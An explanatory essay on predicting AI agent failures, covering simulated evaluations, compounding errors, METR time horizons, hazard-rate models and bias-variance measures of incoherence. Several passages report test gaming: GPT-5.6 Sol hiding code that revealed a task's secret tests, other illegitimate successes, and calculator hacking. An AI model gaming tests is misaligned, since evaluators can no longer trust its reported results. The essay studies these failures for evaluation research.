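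Forecasts based on older conversations are less accurate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) applied the method to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, so outside researchers could repeat the work without access to private data. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, which is enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. The method also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although nobody could have seen this failure when the conversations took place. However, the errors for six categories involving tool use and longer tasks were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where those failures could occur.

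Agents are harder to simulate because the result of each action depends on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an untested model act on the real ones would also be dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, and gave it access to a copy of the original code, the earlier run and records of past tool responses. Another model then tried to tell simulated runs from real ones, and chose the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. When the imitating model had none of this information, the figure was 11.6%.

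OpenAI has since used such simulations for its newest models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps compare the two models on this kind of work, but customers will give Astra different tasks.

OpenAI announced the method as a complement to tests that target particular dangers. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Each simulated conversation also stops after a single response, so it misses any distribution shift that an agent's own mistakes cause later in a run.

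Past conversations are an even poorer guide when a new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. Earlier models had usually given up at obstacles, so records of their work contained few examples of what a more persistent model would do next. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before letting staff use the model again.

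## How errors accumulate over long runs

An agent that seldom makes mistakes can still fail most of its long tasks, because it has so many chances to go wrong. In the simplest model, a task consists of *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and it succeeds only if it gets all of them right. Its chance of success is then *p*ⁿ, which falls to a chosen level *s* when

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

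An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes half of its 69-step tasks. If it gets 99.9% right, it completes half of its 693-step tasks. The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails at the next step, given that it hasn't failed so far. In this model it is always 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of getting a step right, so an agent that has got through 500 steps is as likely to fail at the next one as it was at the first.

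Under this model, runs are hardest to predict when success and failure are about equally likely. If a forecaster knows that *p* is 99%, tasks of 10 steps succeed 90% of the time and tasks of 460 steps 1% of the time, so the forecaster's expected Brier scores are about 0.09 and 0.01. At 69 steps, the chance of success is about 50% and the expected score is 0.25. Forecasts for long tasks are also sensitive to small errors in *p*. A forecaster who believes that *p* is 99.5% will expect the agent to complete 37% of 200-step tasks, when it actually completes 13%. A tester would need well over a thousand steps to tell these two values of *p* apart.

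The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard. If they aren't, the forecaster has to multiply the separate probabilities, and a single hard step can matter more than all the others. For example, if an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each of 99 steps right and a 60% chance on one more, it has a 54% chance of completing the task. Using its average accuracy of 99.5% for every step would give 61%.

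The formula also assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. Suppose an agent understands its instructions well in half of its runs and gets 99.9% of the steps right in those, but only 98.1% in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 53% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% given by the formula, because the mistakes cluster in runs that would have failed anyway.

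Finally, the formula assumes that every mistake ruins the run. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand causes a lasting error, and the 69 steps become 693. But a mistake can make later mistakes more likely, and then the formula overestimates the chance of success.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

The best-studied case of accumulating errors comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. If a network learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver, its training data will show the middle of the road thousands of times and the verge almost never. One small steering mistake by the network can then cause a distribution shift by taking the car to the verge, where the network has almost no examples of how to get back.

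Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much such mistakes can cost. Suppose that in situations the expert gets into, the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and that a run lasts *T* steps. After its first mistake, the learner may be in a situation that the expert never met. In the worst case, it then does the wrong thing at every remaining step, so a first mistake at step *t* spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps. The chance that the first mistake happens at step *t* is at most ε. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

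$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows as ε*T*². If ε is one in 10,000, a run of 100 steps loses up to half a step on average, and a run of 1,000 steps loses up to 50. A tenfold increase in length makes the loss a hundred times larger. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.1 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner first trains on the demonstrations and then acts by itself. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner got into. The learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. In their tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

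The method redefines ε as the learner's error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, including those that follow a mistake. Over *T* steps the learner makes ε*T* mistakes on average. If recovering from each one takes at most *u* steps, the total loss is at most *u*ε*T*, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run. With ε at one in 10,000 and *u* at 5, a run of 1,000 steps loses half a step instead of 50. If a mistake can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again. The new ε may also be higher than the old one, since the situations that follow mistakes tend to be harder.

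Later work shows that the loss need not grow quadratically, even without an expert to correct the learner. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the loss function used in training can be enough to remove any adverse effect of length. The bound also takes ε as given, but longer demonstrations contain more examples, so ε may fall as *T* rises. If doubling the length of the demonstrations halves ε, then ε*T*² only doubles, and the learner loses the same share of a long run as of a short one.

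This result applies when the learner chooses among separate options, as a language model does when it picks a token. A robot arm chooses from a continuous range of movements, and its errors can accumulate much faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) proves that the loss can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the expert is simple and the physical system tends to settle back after a disturbance. The proof covers every learning method that produces a smooth policy with simple randomness. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

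Long runs are very hard to predict when errors grow exponentially. If an error in position grows by 10% per step, one millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and 14 metres after 100. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast this with models that produce discrete tokens, whose losses grow at most as a power of the run's length. These results therefore give no reason to expect a coding agent's own choices to cause exponential growth in errors, although the systems it operates may be unstable.

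### Keeping a running total

Testing whether language models follow any of these patterns requires a task that can be made longer without becoming harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed one in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to many five-letter words. At every turn the experimenter names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (40) and the second is "chair" (−15), the right answers are 40 and then 25. The task needs no planning, and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so a failure must come from carrying out the steps.

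All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their totals soon went wrong. Qwen3-32B did best among the models that answered without first reasoning in writing, and within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even when both started almost without error.

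In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave a talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", referring to models that write one token after another. He used assumptions similar to those behind the formula that makes long tasks look hopeless. Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from that formula, because halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can run with a 50% chance of success. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step raises that number from 69 to 138, and a further quarter of a point raises it to 277. Someone who tested only single steps would see progress slow down while the tasks the model could complete kept getting longer.

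Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the formula doesn't allow for. Models may do worse as the record of the conversation gets longer, or mistakes already in the record may lead to more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. With an error-free record, most models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. As the share of wrong answers in the record rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further.

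Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when the record of its earlier turns already contains some. This happens because the model is trained to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Even models with more than 200 billion weights, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, got worse as experimenters added errors to it. Asking a model to check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from its input reduced it.

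Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake in a run, because the model has no earlier mistakes to copy. The decline before that mistake must have another cause, such as the length of the record. Self-conditioning does its harm in tasks that allow recovery, where it makes another mistake more likely just when the agent needs to repair the last one. This amounts to a larger *u* in the bound for learners that train on their own states.

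Reasoning models seem not to make more errors after earlier ones. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers in the record were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to seek the right answer instead of continuing the text. Such training resembles DAgger because the model learns from situations that its own actions led to. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers works when each turn is this simple, but an agent repairing a program has to build on its earlier work, so it can't ignore its mistakes as easily.

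In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in one turn. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't add more than about six. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the independent-step formula, GPT-5 made about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and later ones presumably do better.

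Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success at such a task is necessary but far from sufficient for long real tasks. Real agents choose among many possible actions, can often reach a goal by several routes, and may go back to correct a mistake, which the paper's main measure doesn't count. They also report self-conditioning on more realistic benchmarks, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

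### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come divided into steps that anyone can count. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It runs an agent several times on each of many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. In METR (2026), a note on the statistics, this curve amounts to

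$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are fitted separately for each agent. At *t* = *h* the agent has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, the task length at which its success rate falls to half. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This is *p*ⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps, and it would follow if tasks were long chains of parts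 that all had to succeed.

If the hazard rate is constant, one measured horizon is enough to calculate all the others. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person a little over three hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about nine minutes.

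Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. People didn't fit the pattern, since they completed about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark and still completed over 20% at 12 hours. Ord says that a constant hazard rate would have predicted 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is only 0.4%, and people beat it by far more than he says.

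Results for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, soon cast doubt on the constant-hazard theory. On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268. Given that 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. This was lower than the 32 minutes it had found for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% horizon was much shorter.

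Part of the gap came from a mistake in the analysis. METR's software penalized steep curves, which made every agent's curve too flat and so tended to lower the 80% horizons. METR corrected this in March 2026, after enlarging the set of tasks. The table shows the corrected values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026, next to the values expected under a constant hazard rate.

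| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min (21–105) | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min (32–132) | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min (27–170) | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min (52–159) | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min (24–109) | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 hours |

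After the correction, the prediction for Opus 4.5 is about twice METR's figure, down from more than three times, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error. But all six agents fall short of the prediction, and Opus 4.6 falls far short. The agents attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't six independent tests of the theory.

The 80% figures are also less direct than they look. METR (2026) explains that both horizons come from a single curve with two adjustable values, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. METR's statistical note gives an example using the Opus 4.6 data. When METR changed the data so that the agent succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, as one would expect from a better agent, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Both estimates changed because a few failures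 on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

One way to explain the short 80% horizons is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls with time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. He suggests that anyone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes seldom fails later, and that people correct their errors better than agents do.

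This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He reads the models' values as clustering around 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, that is 44 minutes, close to the corrected figure of 49.

But an average over different tasks can show a falling hazard rate even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose that 30% of tasks at every length are hard, and an agent's half-life on them is 20 minutes, while the other 70% are easy, and its half-life on them is ten hours. At 27 minutes, the agent succeeds on 39% of the hard tasks and 97% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. At 289 minutes, it fails nearly all of the hard tasks and succeeds on 72% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. This invented example has a constant hazard rate for every task, yet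 it gives the same 80% and 50% horizons that METR first reported for Opus 4.5.

The success rate falls fast at first because the hard tasks are failing. After about two hours, almost all the hard tasks fail, so further length affects only the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

METR's data show signs of such a mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of that length were close to its 50% horizon at the time. If GPT-5's chance of success had been 50% on each task, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Much of the uncertainty in a time horizon therefore seems to come from not knowing which tasks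 the agent can do, as with Devstral-2's repairs, and a forecaster who knew more than a task's length could predict success better than the curve does.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or even from tasks in which the hazard rate rises. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

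Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and so does requiring success in two separate runs, so two successes at one hour should be as likely as one success at two hours. This remains true on average over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix is the same at every length. In the invented example, both chances are 61%. Doubling the length lowers the chance of success more than requiring a second success does if the hazard rate rises during a task, and less if it falls.

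Zhao applied this test to METR's records. For leading models, requiring a second success typically lowered the success rate as much as making the task about 1.3 times as long in the original set of tasks and 1.4 times as long in the enlarged set, rather than twice as long. Taken at face value, this means the hazard rate rises as a task goes on, whereas Hamilton and Ord concluded that it falls. One would expect a rising rate if errors compound.

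The result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that runs of the same task are independent. Two runs that fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty server, look like evidence of a hard task. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs launched at different times. All five leading models in the original set still showed a rising hazard, as did three of the five in the enlarged set that allowed the comparison. But when Zhao kept only the tasks in the enlarged set on which METR had timed people, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models.

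Even a sound result could be interpreted in two ways. The hazard rate may rise within each task, or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as difficult for agents. METR never observes one task at several lengths, so its records can't be used to distinguish these explanations. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on longer and longer portions of the same task. Until someone does this with realistic work, there is no good evidence that agents become either more or less reliable as they go along.

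### What the latest horizons can and cannot predict

The choice of curve has little effect on estimates near the 50% horizon but a large effect at high reliability. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord calculates that the Weibull curve makes the 99% horizon 20 times shorter. The data therefore give almost no guidance to an operator who can't tolerate failures. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty, but its whole set contains only 228 tasks.

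The set also has few tasks long enough to test the strongest agents. The most recent addition to METR's page was the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, when METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview's figure is 17.4 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When METR compared such estimates with actual times on other tasks, 80% were within a factor of four.

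Individual results can depend on a handful of tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, mainly because the model did so well on five research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

A horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. It doesn't measure how long an agent can safely work alone, since agents usually finish much faster. A horizon for one kind of work also doesn't carry over to others. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work that takes people months.

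More recently, cheating has made the measurements harder to interpret. In a report on models from early 2026, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, according to Metavert. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. For instance, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, the model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours.

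METR considers none of these a robust measurement. To predict whether GPT-5.6 Sol will complete a long task as intended, a forecaster would have to know both how often it will make a mistake and how often it will try to cheat. METR believes the rate of cheating may depend on how the instructions are worded.

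## Whether failures in long runs are random or systematic

When an agent fails a long task, its operator will want to know whether it would fail the same way again. Suppose two agents each fail half of their runs. The first always fails the same half of its tasks, while the second has a 50% chance of failing any task each time it tries. With a long record of earlier runs, the operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it will fail, but for the second agent the record shows only a failure rate. The operator can still plan for that rate, for example by checking every result or running each task several times.

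An agent with a wrong goal should fail consistently, so the distinction also matters to the argument that most failures of capable systems will be accidents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents' failures on long tasks as "systematic yet non-obvious", but the best-known measurements suggest that failures become less consistent as runs get longer.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, or are more of a "hot mess". This contradicts an assumption in many arguments about dangerous AI, that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal consistently. To test his idea, he surveyed 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence,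 and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Nobody ranked both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The participants agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. He also suggested that people may find intelligent creatures harder to understand. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things whose purpose people can't see.

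Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion that people should worry less about powerful AI pursuing a wrong goal drew stronger objections. One commenter on his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thought the argument assumed that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if the stronger agent is also more coherent, and called it "obviously wrong". Sohl-Dickstein had himself allowed that a smarter agent might be less coherent and still more effective, because its abilities could grow faster than its coherence declined.

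### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and they did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They ran a model many times on the same task and split its average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

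Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct result. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model gives the same wrong result every time, and 1 if its results differ but average to the correct one.

The measure takes a simple form when a run can only pass or fail. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and let *p* be the chance of success. The average result is *p* and the right result is 1, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to 1 − *p*, which is the failure rate, and therefore

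$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.9, however it fails in the rest. An agent that always fails scores 0, whether it has the wrong goal or lacks the skill.

The measure is more informative across many tasks. If a researcher adds up the squared biases and the variances before dividing, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would succeed if repeated. Of the two agents that each fail half of their runs, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

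Making more mistakes on harder tasks doesn't necessarily raise a model's error-incoherence, although one reader of the research thought it trivially obvious that it would. On a single task, a lower success rate lowers the measure. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 90% of short tasks and always fails the rest. Its error-incoherence is 0, and would still be 0 if it always failed 40% of long tasks and always succeeded at the rest. If it instead had a 60% chance of success on every long task, its error-incoherence would be 0.6, because it would succeed on a second attempt at most of the tasks it failed.

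Hägele and colleagues used several versions of the measure, and not all of them equal *p*. For SWE-bench Verified, they applied the squared-error version to each automated test of a repair, so the measure equals *p* for each test. For multiple-choice questions, one version uses the Brier score over all the options. If the model gives definite answers and all its wrong answers fall on one option, this version also equals *p*. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, it equals (1 + 2*p*)/3, so a model that is never right can score 0.33 by switching between wrong answers.

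Their main multiple-choice results use KL divergence, a version based on the logarithms of probabilities. It penalises a definite wrong answer so heavily that the averaged prediction puts almost all its probability on whichever answer the model gives more often. On a question with two options, error-incoherence is then about *p*/(1 − *p*) when *p* is below a half and nearly 1 when *p* is above a half. The table compares this with the squared-error version.

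| Success rate | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In Hägele and colleagues' main multiple-choice tests, the leading models gave a probability for each option instead of a definite answer, so their responses could reflect uncertainty. A model that assigned 50% to A and 50% to B every time would have no variance, and all its error would count as bias. They found the same trends with definite answers and with the Brier version, so the trends don't seem to depend on the choice of formula. But a particular value is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

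### Longer runs fail less consistently

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They collected 30 answers to each question, three for each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. Some of the variance therefore comes from the prompt, which a forecaster could know in advance.

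They also ran the models through SWE-bench Verified 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task. They then used Model-Written Evals, a set of questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the models would accept changes to their goals. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected in almost every sample.

In all these tests, error-incoherence rose with the length of the run, whether Hägele and colleagues measured length in reasoning tokens or actions. They call this their most robust finding. It suggests that past failures help less in predicting which long tasks an agent will fail than which short ones.

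Runs also tend to be longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at their median length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs, meaning that when a long run was wrong, another long run on the same question was more likely to give a different answer than with shorter runs.

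*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this check doesn't settle the matter. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. That would be a property of the question, not the model. The objection fits the arithmetic well, because if a model gives definite answers and its success rate on a question stays the same, the Brier version can rise only if the wrong answers spread over more options. The objection is less convincing for SWE-bench, which has no answer options, though a long repair may also offer more ways to go wrong.

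The association with length looks solid, but its cause is uncertain. Ghosal and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that length itself matters. When they forced reasoning models to continue past their normal stopping point, the answers became more varied and less accurate. However, the researchers did this by inserting words into the models' reasoning, which may not have the same effect as reasoning that runs long on its own.

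Developers also let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly lowered error-incoherence in all except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps a model go back and correct mistakes. The drop in error-incoherence was much smaller than the gap between long and short runs on the same question, so raising the budget is unlikely to close that gap.

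### Larger models and a known goal

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. Both bias and variance fell as models grew, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. On those questions, error-incoherence also rose with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

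Error-incoherence can rise because a model succeeds more often, so this result doesn't show that larger models behave more erratically on hard questions. On a pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so a model that improves from 30% to 60% on every such task doubles its error-incoherence even though it fails less often. The multiple-choice versions differ in detail, but they can also rise when a model that was always wrong starts getting some answers right.

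To study the effect of network size on a task with a known goal, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and was shaped like a stretched bowl. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million weights, and they learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, using 20,000 recorded searches of 4,096 steps each. Each network then ran its own searches from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each, with every step starting where the previous one ended.

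Larger networks followed the optimiser's path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Error-incoherence also rose during the search at every network size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

The variance in this experiment differs from that in the others. The networks ran at temperature zero, so the variance seems to come from the different starting points and not from chance during the run. Someone who knew the starting point could predict the whole search by running a copy of the network. The experiment shows how errors can grow unevenly over many steps, but it isn't evidence that they are unpredictable.

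### Averaging several attempts

If errors vary between runs, averaging several runs should cancel some of them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the model's stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For a task with a 60% success rate, averaging four results would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06. Total error would fall from 0.40 to 0.22, and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, would fall from 0.60 to 0.27.

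An agent can seldom average its actions over repeated runs. If it would delete a file in three runs out of ten, there is no average action to take, and many actions are hard to undo. When operators need only an answer, they can still take a majority vote across runs, but this helps only if the right answer is the more common one. With two options and nine votes, a 60% success rate rises to 73%, while a 40% success rate falls to 27%. Voting makes the outcome more predictable in both cases but less accurate in the second.

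*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agree. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were identical in each comparison. Wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On GPQA's hardest subset, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 65% to 77%. The models also got different problems wrong in the two modes, but agreement was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems both modes often got wrong.

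Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter and found that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. Their findings could both be true, because turning reasoning on may make a model settle on one wrong answer, while its answers may still vary more when it reasons for unusually long. Agreement between a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than a user might think.

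The models were also wrong less often when they reasoned. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using a vote among eight answers instead of a single answer removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated Hägele and colleagues' measurements on newer models, but several related experiments suggest that agents still fail both randomly and systematically. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses 22 leading models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. In 515 of the model-task combinations (about 22%), the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Three runs will miss many such cases, since a model with a 90% chance of success on a task would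 have mixed results only 27% of the time.

Other results show many repeated errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, which tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, found 61 cases in which a model took nearly the same actions in every run of a hard task. The automatic grader marked 52 of these wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in different words, leaving about 36 cases in which a model consistently made a real mistake.

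*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) has models choose from lists of candidates and presents each list in eight orders. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of the recent models tested, made the same choice in all eight orders on 46% of questions, and 18% of those choices were wrong. None of these experiments measures how the share of repeated errors changes with the length of a run, so it is still unknown whether the main finding holds for current agents.

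### Inconsistent errors and misaligned goals

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics have objected more to this conclusion than to the measurements.

The LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the research switches between a technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error counts as incoherent, but it makes few errors and might be very good at pursuing a goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent by the same measure.

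Results for one kind of coherence also may not hold for another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven leading models state probabilities that obey the laws of probability. The length of a model's reasoning did not predict this kind of coherence in any of the seven.

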